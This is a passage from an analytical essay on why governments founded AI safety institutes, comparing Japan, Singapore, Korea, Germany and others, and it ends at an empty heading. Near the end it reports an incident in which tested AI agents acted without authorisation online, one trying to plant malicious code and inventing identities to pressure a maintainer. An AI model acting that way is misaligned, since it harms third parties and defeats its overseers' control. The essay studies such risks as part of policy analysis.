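The Network also cannot share the information its members most want. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, suggests that the UK and US institutes ask whether information contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help somebody misuse AI or build more powerful systems. Standards, testing software and advice on running an institute can be shared easily under these criteria. Detailed testing methods should be judged case by case. Results from unreleased models should not be shared with the Network until the models are released, because companies that give access voluntarily could stop doing so. On this view, a new member gets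 help setting up an institute but does not see test results before a model's release. That help is still useful to a small institute, which needs working methods before it can use secret results.

TIME also noted the absence of China, which by then had some of the strongest AI developers. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought individual Chinese experts or research centres might join as observers even if the United States refused to admit their government, but no Chinese body has joined.

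The most recent criticism, from Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, is that taking part in a joint test does not give a country the ability to carry one out alone. They coded what each member did in the three joint exercises, which gave them 29 records. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenyan researchers progressed from checking Kiswahili responses to writing new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for scoring them. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had the least control over the graders. Adan and colleagues also found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

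One answer is that a division of labour need not be unfair. Canada is rich and has plenty of AI researchers, so it may have chosen its role, and Kenya's role grew within a few months. The published records cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role. But the criticism is right that the Network has not yet provided a way for members without computing power or access to models to acquire them.

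Membership of the Network alone cannot explain why Australia founded an institute, because Australia was already a member and taking part in the tests before it announced one. It ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, using its national science agency, a university and two private organisations for the work on agents. By July 2026 its new institute was contributing to the Network's guidance, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

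## Japan, Singapore and Korea: institutes inside existing agencies

Japan, Singapore and South Korea relied on existing organisations to set up their institutes, much as Australia had done for its tests. Japan chose an IT agency as host, Singapore a university research centre and South Korea an electronics laboratory. This saved time and money, but it makes their motives harder to judge. A government that puts its institute inside an existing agency may only want to be seen to have one. It may also have looked at the British institute and decided that local engineers could do such work better where they already were, or it may have been in a hurry because it had a summit to attend in a few weeks.

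The three countries set up their institutes differently. The Centre for Future Generations classed Japan's institute as built from scratch, even though an existing agency hosted it, and Singapore's as an existing body with a new role. It suggested that new bodies might be faster and more flexible, while converted ones could draw on expertise they already had. South Korea's institute opened after the Centre made this comparison, as a new unit within an existing laboratory.

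### Japan

Six weeks after the Bletchley summit, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party asked for an AI safety institute in an urgent proposal, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The party praised the government for leading the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 had agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. But it warned that international attention was already moving beyond rule-making, citing the summit, the American and British institutes, Biden's executive order and security guidelines that agencies from 18 countries had drawn up. It wanted an institute that worked across ministries and brought in experts on national security and cybersecurity as well as AI.

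Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced plans for a Japanese AI safety institute on 21 December 2023, while closing a 25-minute meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. He said Japan therefore needed a body that could work with them, study ways of evaluating safety and write standards. The council had met to discuss the Hiroshima process, guidelines for businesses and its plans for the next year, and the minutes record no debate about whether Japan should have an institute.

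Kishida pointed to which countries had institutes rather than to what the institutes had found. This suggests emulation, though neither foreign institute had published any test results he could cite. He also wanted Japan to have a counterpart to them, which was a practical reason as well as a matter of prestige. An institute could also support Japan's diplomatic project. In *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）*, a video message to the Seoul summit, Kishida (2024) argued that international discussion of AI safety was essential for getting companies to follow the Hiroshima code.

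At first the government had a more ambitious design in mind. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reported that the institute might accredit AI companies, a role quite unlike that of the British institute, which had ruled out certifying anything. Accreditation was not among the main responsibilities when the institute opened on 14 February 2024, 55 days after Kishida's announcement. The host was the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the economy and industry ministry, gave "growing international interests about the AI safety" as the reason for the launch. It listed three provisional responsibilities:

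- research on criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety
- "Examining the methods of AI Safety evaluation"
- collaboration with institutes abroad, with the American and British ones mentioned by name.

None of these required the institute to test a model. In a presentation that June, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) described its role as supporting the government by "conducting surveys on AI safety, examining evaluation methods, and creating standards".

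The institute answers to an unusual number of ministries. A council in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the government, considers the important decisions. A steering committee inside the institute reports to the council, and the IPA supplies the secretariat. METI named nine ministries and agencies at the launch. By August 2025 health, agriculture and transport had joined, making twelve, and the institute also listed five partner organisations, including the research institute RIKEN (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The institute's annual report, *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), calls it a "virtual" organisation whose members have different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The report also notes that Britain had put policy and technical decisions together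 in one department.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since 1 September 2025, has brought the institute more work. Article 16 provides for government investigations into AI, on subjects including deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property and discrimination in hiring. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan from April, proposed that the institute provide technical support for these investigations. Article 18 is the basis for a national AI plan. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the draft of the first plan would double the institute's staff of about 30 and that the government expected the institute to develop a system for evaluating AI.

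A draft of the second plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, followed half a year later. Under the draft, the institute, which two years earlier had been studying how others might test models, would itself evaluate high-performance AI that could threaten national security. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported in June 2026 that the government had in mind the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

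### Singapore

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, Singapore made an existing research centre its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's technology and media regulator, gave the title to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre carries out and funds research on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing private information.

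Singapore already had experience of testing AI. When minister Josephine Teo launched the centre in June 2022, the government also presented A.I. Verify, a framework and set of tools that companies can use to test their own AI systems, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). That was six months before ChatGPT's release and almost a year before Britain announced its taskforce.

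Singapore drew on this history to make the official case for its institute, presenting itself as a country with something to offer. Kishida had instead argued that Japan needed something other countries had. The Digital Trust Centre wrote that Singapore's institute would work on "addressing the gaps in global AI safety science", building on the country's existing work in evaluation and testing. It would also bring Singapore's researchers together, cooperate with institutes abroad and provide scientific advice on governing AI. Its initial areas of interest were testing, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance (for example, identifying AI-generated material), and governance.

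Responsibility is easier to trace in Singapore than in Japan. IMDA sets the basic policy, represents the institute abroad, and shares the technical work with the centre. The Singapore AI Safety Institute now focuses its testing on agents and on AI in different languages and cultures. It has worked with the South Korean institute to examine whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and with the Canadian institute to examine whether automated graders are consistent across languages. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on AI and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking. The British institute's founding plans focused more on sudden advances in what models can do.

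### South Korea

South Korea also committed at the Seoul summit to creating an institute, but opened it six months later, on 27 November 2024. According to 유, 노 and colleagues at the country's Software Policy & Research Institute, the South Korean government made its plan official in Seoul after the Bletchley summit had drawn other countries into work on AI safety and Britain, the United States and Japan had founded institutes.

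The science ministry also cited the summit when the institute opened. In *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea's AI Research Hub* (2024), it recalled that leaders had stressed the importance of establishing institutes and that President Yoon Suk Yeol had committed to the effort. Of the three governments, South Korea's emphasized the joint undertaking most in its reasons, though it was citing a summit it had co-hosted.

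The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory in Daejeon, hosts Korea's institute. The new institute opened in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, with its own director and three sections. The ministry described it as a research hub, whereas Japan's institute had said that it was not a research and development organisation.

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which gives Korea's institute its legal mandate, in December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its work: defining and analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation criteria and methods, researching safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The institute must also support the application of Article 32, which requires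 companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

The institute does not enforce these duties, so it still has no regulatory powers of its own. But the ministry can use the institute's methods when it decides whether a company has met its obligations, so companies have more reason to care about those methods than if they were only advice. Japan's institute is moving in the same direction, as it plans to support Article 16 investigations. No comparable statute supports the British institute's work.

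### What they took from Britain and the United States

The most direct evidence of borrowing is in documents called crosswalks, which match the parts of one framework to the corresponding parts of another. A company following the first can then see how much of the second it already satisfies. Among its first tasks in 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute planned to translate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and produce two crosswalks between it and Japan's own guidelines for businesses. Singapore extended AI Verify to generative AI and then worked with NIST on a similar document for it, TechNode Global reported.

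Crosswalks are ambiguous evidence. They show that Japan and Singapore had their own ideas, since a government that had merely copied NIST would have no second framework to compare. They also show that both countries wanted those ideas to fit American ones. But NIST's framework is older than any AI safety institute, so Japan and Singapore might well have aligned their rules with NIST's even without the Bletchley summit.

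British influence on the daily work is harder to find. Singapore and Britain signed an agreement for their institutes to exchange knowledge, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. Japanese staff visited Britain during the 2025 financial year, but the trips their annual report describes in most detail were about certification. They met standards specialists and people from the Alan Turing Institute, and held similar meetings in Germany, France, Switzerland and Luxembourg. These visits may have taught them more about European standards than about how British officials test frontier models.

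One country's influence on another should be easier to trace in software. The British institute released Inspect, its free program for running evaluations, in May 2024. Singapore launched its own toolkit, Project Moonshot, three weeks later, on 31 May (Abdullah, 2024, *Singapore rolls out toolkit to test generative AI safety*). That is too soon for Moonshot to have begun as a response to Inspect's release. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has since used Moonshot in the Network's tests of agents.

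Japan released an open-source evaluation tool in September 2025 to help companies apply its guides on safety evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The annual report does not mention Inspect, but the tool's code is public, so a researcher could check whether any of it comes from Inspect. No comparable trace of Inspect has been found for South Korea's institute, but that institute has also published less.

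Singapore has the best claim to original work. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) contrasts the country's approach with importing models of governance from the United States or Europe. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads the Digital Trust Centre, gives the example of asking a model to criticise the monarchy, which is normal in one society and offensive in another. He recommends first testing in a familiar language whether a model's answers are culturally acceptable, then testing other languages. Evaluators who test culture and language at the same time cannot tell whether a bad answer comes from poor language skills or poor judgement.

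Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore adds that users can get past a model's safeguards by switching languages within a single prompt. Evaluators who test only in English would miss this. He sees the lack of suitable data as the main obstacle to testing for it.

Singapore also differs in what it tests. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot, begun in February 2025, pairs testing companies with firms that already use generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The pilot aims to learn whether finished products work safely, which testing the underlying model alone cannot show. In one project, testing with Moonshot showed that an AI mathematics tutor was answering questions about science, a fault that would matter to a school even though it poses no weapons risk.

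IMDA's claim is fair for AI Verify and the language tests, which drew little on British work, but less convincing for the institute, whose name and international role came from abroad. Japan's institute has also started work that reflects the country's own economy and language. It runs groups on healthcare and robotics, and in October 2025 it brought Japanese developers together to build a shared safety benchmark for language models. Neighbouring countries also borrow from one another. Japan listed AI Verify among the references for its crosswalk with the United States, sent staff to Singapore's red-teaming contest and worked with Singapore on translating safety benchmarks.

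### What the choice of host shows

The institutes should differ in the following ways, depending on whether these governments were copying a label, adapting a foreign model or hurrying to meet a deadline.

| | Copying a label (emulation) | Adapting a model (learning) | Hurrying before a summit (coordination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expertise | Has little to do with the choice of host | The host or its partners already know the subject | Matters less than how soon the host can start |
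| New tasks | Few, with old projects continuing under a new name | Chosen for local needs, with reasons for departing from the original | Vague at the launch and more definite later |
| Borrowed tools | Copied whole, or absent because little new work begins | Selected, changed or combined with local ones | Few before the deadline, more afterwards |

Singapore fits parts of all three columns. The date suggests coordination, and giving an existing centre a second title was the fastest option. Some of the early work also looks like relabelling. The Digital Trust Centre listed six research projects, each with a note on its relevance to the institute. One project, on verifiable computation (proving that a computer has done a calculation correctly), had the note "Enhance LLM". In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether the centre had really become like the first institutes.

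Singapore's later work on agents and languages and its prior expertise both count against the idea that it wanted only a label. But Singapore knew how to test AI because of its own earlier programme, so its expertise does not show that officials had learned from studying how the British institute performed. The simplest explanation is that Singapore adopted the name from others, took a seat in the Network and continued with work it already valued.

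South Korea matches the coordination column best, except for speed. It took more than six months to open an institute that it had promised at a summit, while Japan, which had no summit to prepare for, took 55 days. Using an existing agency still saved time, because the ministry could open the institute within the year, as promised, before parliament had passed the new law. The institute's tasks became more specific after the launch, as one would expect if the promise came first. They also suit South Korea's decision to regulate powerful AI systems, so they seem adapted to local needs, although officials in a hurry could have chosen the same tasks by asking what work the new law would require.

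Japan is harder to classify, partly because much of its expertise was outside the IPA. In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office admitted that the institute had not become a command centre for the national research laboratories that study AI safety and was only using their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making Japanese-language models safer, and the safety institute supplied them to other countries under its own name. Contractors, including the technology company NEC, built an automated evaluation tool that the institute also released as its own. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money.

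These examples support the view that Japan at first had a safety institute in name only. Still, writing safety guides for companies was new work, and it suited a country that relied on voluntary guidelines. Kishida's decision therefore looks mostly like emulation, with officials later adapting the institute to Japan's ministries and rules.

Japan's officials studied foreign institutes more closely two years later. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, like Britain's, and her party wanted to use the British institute as the benchmark. Matching Britain's headcount sounds more like emulation than learning. The Cabinet Office's plan went further and sorted foreign approaches into three types. In Britain and the United States, the government builds its own ability to evaluate models. The EU and France rely on law and market rules, while Singapore, Canada and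 South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities.

The officials proposed to combine the best of each. Companies and public bodies would develop benchmarks together, the government would learn to run evaluations itself, and the institute would provide technical help with laws and guidelines where needed. This selective borrowing is what we would expect if Japan was learning from other countries' institutes, and the officials were also unusually candid in listing what Japan's first design could not do. But the plan compares the foreign institutes mainly by their staff, budgets and activities. It gives no example of a British or American test that made a model safer or changed a company's decision to release one.

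## The later institutes and what they could learn

Japan's officials compared foreign institutes in detail two years after Japan had founded its own. Governments that decided later could do this before founding theirs. They could read test results, see what mistakes earlier institutes had made, and ask British or American staff what they would do differently. If learning contributed much to the spread, it should be easiest to find among the later adopters: Canada, France, India, Australia, Germany and perhaps Kenya.

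### What would count as learning

Government officials would show that they had learned from an earlier institute if they cited a particular result, such as a test that revealed a dangerous capability. Avoiding a known fault or choosing a different design because of the earlier institute's experience would also count.

Later institutes could learn from the British institute's weaknesses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, points out that ministers created the institute without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The institute also has no power to compel companies. Governments that set up later institutes might establish them by statute or give them a right of access to models.

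A different design does not by itself show that a government learned from earlier institutes, because the government may simply have less money or different ministries. South Korea, for example, gave its institute a statutory basis, but did so in one article of a general law on AI, and nothing suggests that British troubles prompted it. Evidence of learning also has to predate the decision and come from officials or from advice they used, because a think tank's paper shows only what a government could have known.

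Learning about AI is also different from learning about institutes. If British testers find that a model can break into company networks, a foreign minister learns that AI has become more dangerous. The minister learns about institutes only if they also conclude that a country without an institute would have found out too late or not at all.

| Government | Decision | What it could already read |
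|---|---|---|
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | British progress reports, but no test results |
| India and France | 30 and 31 January 2025 | The first British results, the British and American tests of two unreleased models, and the Network's pilot exercise |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | All of these, two more joint exercises, and the British and American governments' reasons for renaming their institutes |
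| Germany | 8 June 2026 | All of these, the British institute's report on trends in AI capabilities, and its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |

Kenya is missing from the table because it has no known decision date.

### Canada and France

Canada promised money for its institute before the British institute had published any results, so it does not count as a late adopter here. The government said that the institute would help Canada understand and protect itself against the risks of advanced AI, and would work with international partners. It could have given those reasons whether it was copying Britain or reacting to the warnings of 2023.

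Canada had time to learn from Britain how to design its institute, but the design it chose looks like an adaptation to local conditions instead. By the time the institute opened in November 2024, the government had divided the work between the National Research Council, a federal agency that runs the government's own projects, and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds work by university scientists. This arrangement suits a country whose AI expertise is mostly in universities, and no official statement links it to Britain's experience.

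*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Canada had recently established an institute, but that its AI and Data Act, a 2022 bill that might have supported the institute's work, had failed. This left the institute dependent on companies' goodwill, a weakness it shared with the British one. The government had not chosen this arrangement, because the bill was still before parliament when it promised the institute's funding. Institutes that nobody has to obey provoke little opposition, however, which may be one reason they spread so easily.

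France could have read much more before it announced its institute, INESIA, shortly before the Paris summit. INESIA groups existing bodies and has no legal personality of its own. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Offices responsible for national security and for industry steer it together.

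France started INESIA with existing staff, although a close study of the British institute might have suggested that its success came from hiring researchers from leading AI companies. France's choice was reasonable, since two of INESIA's members already ran a centre for evaluating AI, and the government could have something ready for the summit. But the choice shows no sign of British influence beyond the basic idea. It would be unfair to blame France for ignoring Japan's difficulty in running an institute through many agencies, because the Japanese institute's report on it came out a year later.

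### India, Kenya and the argument about different needs

The push for an Indian institute began outside the government. In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) compared institutes abroad in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India. They found that the institutes differed in their host agencies and legal powers, and argued that India should have its own.

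Their case for an Indian institute, though, relied little on how any of these had performed. They mentioned that the British institute had tested five models, but not what it found. They argued that an institute would support the safety work in India's national AI programme, help prevent burdensome regulation, make Indian testing compatible with foreign markets, and keep India involved in international discussions, including the next summit in France. The last argument proved well timed, since India went on to co-chair that summit.

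The Indian government had opened public consultations on an institute by October 2024, according to *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024). It chose a "hub-and-spoke" design, in which a small central office at the electronics and IT ministry directs work at universities and other research organisations. The British institute does much of its research with its own staff. The Indian design draws on expertise the country already has and avoids competing with AI companies for staff. But it may make it harder to keep secrets or to test an unreleased model quickly, because the people with the right skills work for different organisations.

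The public record does not identify a founding decision, director or host agency for a Kenyan institute. Kenya seems to take part in the Network through government officials and researchers, which the Network's rules allow. Lists of institutes differ on whether to include Kenya. Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) includes Kenya and India among the countries that have one. Bitkom's position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) leaves both out but includes China.

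When the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, the Australian government listed representatives of every member except Kenya. Kenya may have had no director to send, or it may have been unable to pay for the trip. Its researchers contributed to the agent tests published at that meeting, so Kenya was doing some of an institute's work whether or not it had an institute.

Some people would object to judging either country by British standards. Iyer suggested that a second wave of institutes could look very different, especially in developing countries, which might want to promote innovation and the benefits of AI as well as safety. On this view, India and Kenya are answering different questions from the British institute, such as whether a model gives safe advice in Telugu or Kiswahili, or whether it understands local forms of fraud.

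The Network's exercises support part of this argument. Adan and colleagues found that automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a British institute working mainly in English could miss faults that affect hundreds of millions of people. India also has less to gain from copying Britain's approach to frontier models, because American and Chinese companies build most of them and don't have to show them to the Indian government before release.

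*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a well-resourced institute for the whole continent. The institute would develop local tools for detecting harm, bring African priorities into international debates, and secure advanced computing power to evaluate frontier models. A country that works only on local needs may be doing so because it cannot afford to test frontier models.

The argument also risks excusing any institute, because if every difference from Britain reflects a different need, none could count as a poor copy. A fairer test is whether an institute does the work its government says the country needs. India has described that work and chosen a structure that could deliver it. Kenya has done useful work but has no institute to judge, so the argument is a better defence of Kenya's contribution to the Network than of calling Kenya an adopter.

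Neither country meets the standard for learning. India's institute differs from the British one in sensible ways, and the people who argued for it knew the alternatives, but no official explanation connects the design to an earlier institute's experience.

### Australia

Australia announced its institute eighteen months after signing the Seoul Statement, and in between, its main plan for AI safety was legislation. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but dropped them in December 2025, a week after announcing the institute, and chose to rely on existing laws. The timing suggests that the institute partly replaced the abandoned rules. This would also explain why its tasks include helping to ensure that companies obey Australian law and advising on whether new legislation is needed. Neither task was in the British institute's original mission.

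Australia had more direct experience of the work than any other late adopter. It had taken part in the Network's joint tests, relying on four outside organisations for the work on agents. Australia and Canada also led the writing of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content.

Officials could have concluded from this experience that Australia needed an institute, because coordinating so many contributors is awkward and none of them can speak for the government, or equally that it could manage without one. The government's decision suggests that it drew the first conclusion, but it did not mention the joint tests when it explained the decision publicly. An internal paper on the costs of contracting out the work would be good evidence of learning, though more from Australia's own experience than from Britain's.

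### Why Germany decided in June 2026

Germany is the best test of whether later institutes learned from earlier ones, because it decided last and had a long public debate about its institute. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, approved the institute on 8 June 2026. The government formally announced that the institute had begun work on 31 August. Observers have explained the decision in at least three ways.

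Pralle and colleagues describe it as carrying out Germany's commitment in the Seoul Statement. Bitkom likewise wrote in its position paper that the government now planned to keep its promise. But Germany took 748 days to do so. In March 2025, Fox and Leicht (2025), two members of the Berlin think tank KIRA, complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that nothing had happened since Seoul. Nothing visible happened for another year, so the promise cannot explain why the government acted when it did.

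The second explanation is that Germany wanted what Britain had. According to dpa, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the new body was modelled on the British institute. Bitkom welcomed the decision, saying Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. Fox and Leicht had compared AI policy to a race in which Germany had not even reached the stadium, and they credited the British institute with helping to make Britain the third most important power in the field. These statements all concern a country's standing among others, as one would expect if Germany was emulating Britain.

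But Britain's example was also available throughout those two years. Germany also did little to enjoy the prestige when its institute finally opened. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the institute started work without a photo opportunity or ceremony.

The situation changed in 2026, when Anthropic warned that its model Claude Mythos could find vulnerabilities in operating systems and delayed its release. The British institute then tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%), but for anyone defending a network, the important finding was that a model could finish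 the attack at all.

These results reached German politicians quickly. On 7 May, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, 2026), a letter from an association of more than 600 German AI companies, described the British test and warned that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of their abilities. A public debate began about whether criminals could use Mythos against German banks, and Wählisch writes that this brought the idea of an institute to wider attention. The National Security Council made its decision 32 days after the letter. CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models* reported that the decision followed the council's discussions of what increasingly capable AI meant for cybersecurity.

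The timing strongly suggests that alarm over Mythos was the trigger, but that does not explain why Germany responded with an institute. Rothe and colleagues asked for other measures, including European systems for defending against AI-assisted attacks, research funding, and a temporary taskforce of experts from companies, universities and security agencies. The government could also have given more staff to its cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). But proposals for an institute had circulated since at least March 2025, and a group of researchers had published a broader design that October. When the alarm came, the government therefore had a plan available and could say it was keeping an earlier promise.

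Some of the most alarming news about Mythos came from another government's institute, so Mythos was not purely a common shock either. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a German research centre for trustworthy AI, noted that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Mythos, and that this made the question more urgent. The German government at first had no access to the model. German officials could therefore see both a dangerous capability and the advantage of having a body that could test for it.

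That is the best case for learning in any of the countries here, because it involves a specific result and benefit. The lesson may still be wrong. Britain might have had early access because of its institute's skill, or because it is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Fox and Leicht worried that American plans for cooperation on AI might include only the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the alliance matters more than the institute, Germany could build an excellent testing body and still not get early access to the next model like Mythos. The EU's legal powers over AI companies did not guarantee it early access either. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* noted that there was still no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI on testing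 frontier models for cyber risks.

These explanations are incomplete, because Italy heard the same news about Mythos and has not founded an institute. One difference is that Germany had created its National Security Council in the summer of 2025, which gave ministries a place to make a joint decision quickly. Dated drafts from the ministries would show how much this mattered and whether officials had started planning an institute before Mythos. If they had, the alarm only sped up a decision that was already coming.

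### What Germans wanted from the British model

The debate over how to design the German institute led to far more detailed study of a foreign model than Japan's debate did in 2023. Participants agreed that Britain's institute was worth imitating but disagreed about why it had worked.

Bitkom wanted the institute to study only frontier models and their effects on national security and sovereignty. The subjects it listed were offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It wanted to leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies already responsible for them. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted a broader remit that included privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in health care, public services and policing. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind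 a detailed concept for the institute, told CERTAIN that it should be a "roof with interfaces" to companies, scientists and authorities, rather than one more centre in a fragmented field.

Fox and Leicht used British experience to support the narrow option, arguing that a tight focus on national security had helped the British institute lead parts of technical risk research. This is plausible, but the British institute also had more money than others and a head start, so we cannot tell from its record how much the focus contributed.

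The government has so far described the institute's scope both narrowly and broadly. The security council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, but in the August announcement the government promised a second phase covering broader subjects, including the opportunities of AI, and said the institute would pass findings to business and civil society. Pralle and colleagues warn that this vagueness is a problem, because a company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will want to know whether the institute could later move into areas closer to regulation. They also suggest that the institute should look at specialised models as well as general-purpose ones, because a model trained on genomes might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen.

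Pay is a problem because German law generally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The British institute pays more than the rest of the civil service, and it recruited well-known researchers within weeks. Bitkom concluded from this that the government should first hire a technical head with an international reputation, because good researchers follow one another, and should release the institute's budget in stages as top people join. Releasing the budget in stages is a sensible protection against funding an institute that has nobody able to test a model.

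The main proposal on legal form was also the proposed solution for pay. Fox and Leicht, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues all favour a GmbH, a limited liability company, wholly owned by the federal government. Germany already has one in SPRIND, which funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay higher salaries where there are compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry 30% of its annual federal money across financial years and use it as projects change.

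The British institute is part of a government department, not a company, and ministers were able to give it unusual freedom there. German advisers concluded that copying this structure would not bring the same advantages, because a normal German authority would have to follow the pay rules, so they recommended a different structure to get the same result. They chose differently because of a predecessor's experience, as the standard for learning requires, but their choice is still only a recommendation. In July 2026 the German government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal form.

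A GmbH would not be enough on its own. Pralle and colleagues point out that the freedoms come from the special law rather than the company form, so parliament would have to pass a similar law for the institute. As sole owner, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. This would keep the institute accountable to elected politicians, but it would also allow a new government to redirect it. Wählisch cites the Trump administration's changes to the American institute and recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings as partial protection.

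The hardest question is how far to separate the institute from regulators. In its first phase it is a "virtual" organisation staffed by the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The institute is not a regulator, but both host agencies are. The Federal Network Agency is central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company voluntarily shows the institute a weakness in its model, and the Federal Network Agency then uses the information to ask the European Commission to act against the company. A company that foresaw this would show the institute less. They suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two agencies, and no confidential information about particular developers.

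Wählisch worries that the British institute cannot require anyone to fix a dangerous capability it finds, and that it may hesitate to criticise a company it depends on for access. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand changes, when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU's AI Office must be involved, and when to tell the public.

Both concerns are difficult to satisfy at once, because companies have less reason to cooperate voluntarily when findings are more certain to lead to action. Germany could reduce the conflict by publishing a high threshold, so that companies know the institute would pass on only evidence of severe danger. It could also require access by law, but the main German proposals reject regulatory powers. Bitkom's position deserves some caution because, by its own account, its 2,300 members include nearly all the industry's global players,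 and some of them may prefer a tester that cannot give orders. But the argument about trust does not depend on Bitkom, since Fox and Leicht also made it.

### How much Germany learned

Germany comes closest to the standard. Its advisers cited British results, identified the conditions behind them and adapted them to German law. Wildberger wanted the institute to test new models such as Mythos quickly, which Germany had just found it could not do. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the published design expressly makes the institute non-regulatory, as in Britain, and that the government says it will follow foreign examples while suiting German needs.

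Germany's first steps seem to draw less on other countries' experience. The government created the institute without a statute, as Britain had. It put the work inside two enforcement agencies, against the advice of the people who had studied Britain most closely. It also made two ministries responsible, although Bitkom had asked for one clear lead and Japan's institute had reported only a few months earlier that layers of governance made it slow to respond. Using existing agencies was the quickest way to start, and the arrangement is temporary, so Germany may have learned these lessons and be waiting to apply them in the law that sets up the permanent institute.

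The choice of location is a small example of this. Saarbrücken, Munich, Darmstadt and Dresden all had supporters, but the government chose Berlin for the first phase so that the institute would be close to the ministries it advises. Pralle and colleagues see the British institute's London location as support for this choice. They also mention that Germany moved its foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons, so the government had its own precedent and may not have needed the British one.

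Germany can also learn from a British failure. In July 2026, between the German decision and the announcement, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it, but it discovered the incident itself and made it public. Wählisch recommends that Germany adopt strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and independent review of serious incidents.

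When the digital ministry announced the German institute's launch, it referred to recent publications on AI safety incidents and to increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. If the British report was one of those publications, an earlier institute's failure has already influenced how Germany explains its institute, though not necessarily how it will run tests. German officials can also ask their British counterparts for advice. In September, both host agencies joined a deputy director from the British institute on a Berlin panel, AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026).

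### The next candidate

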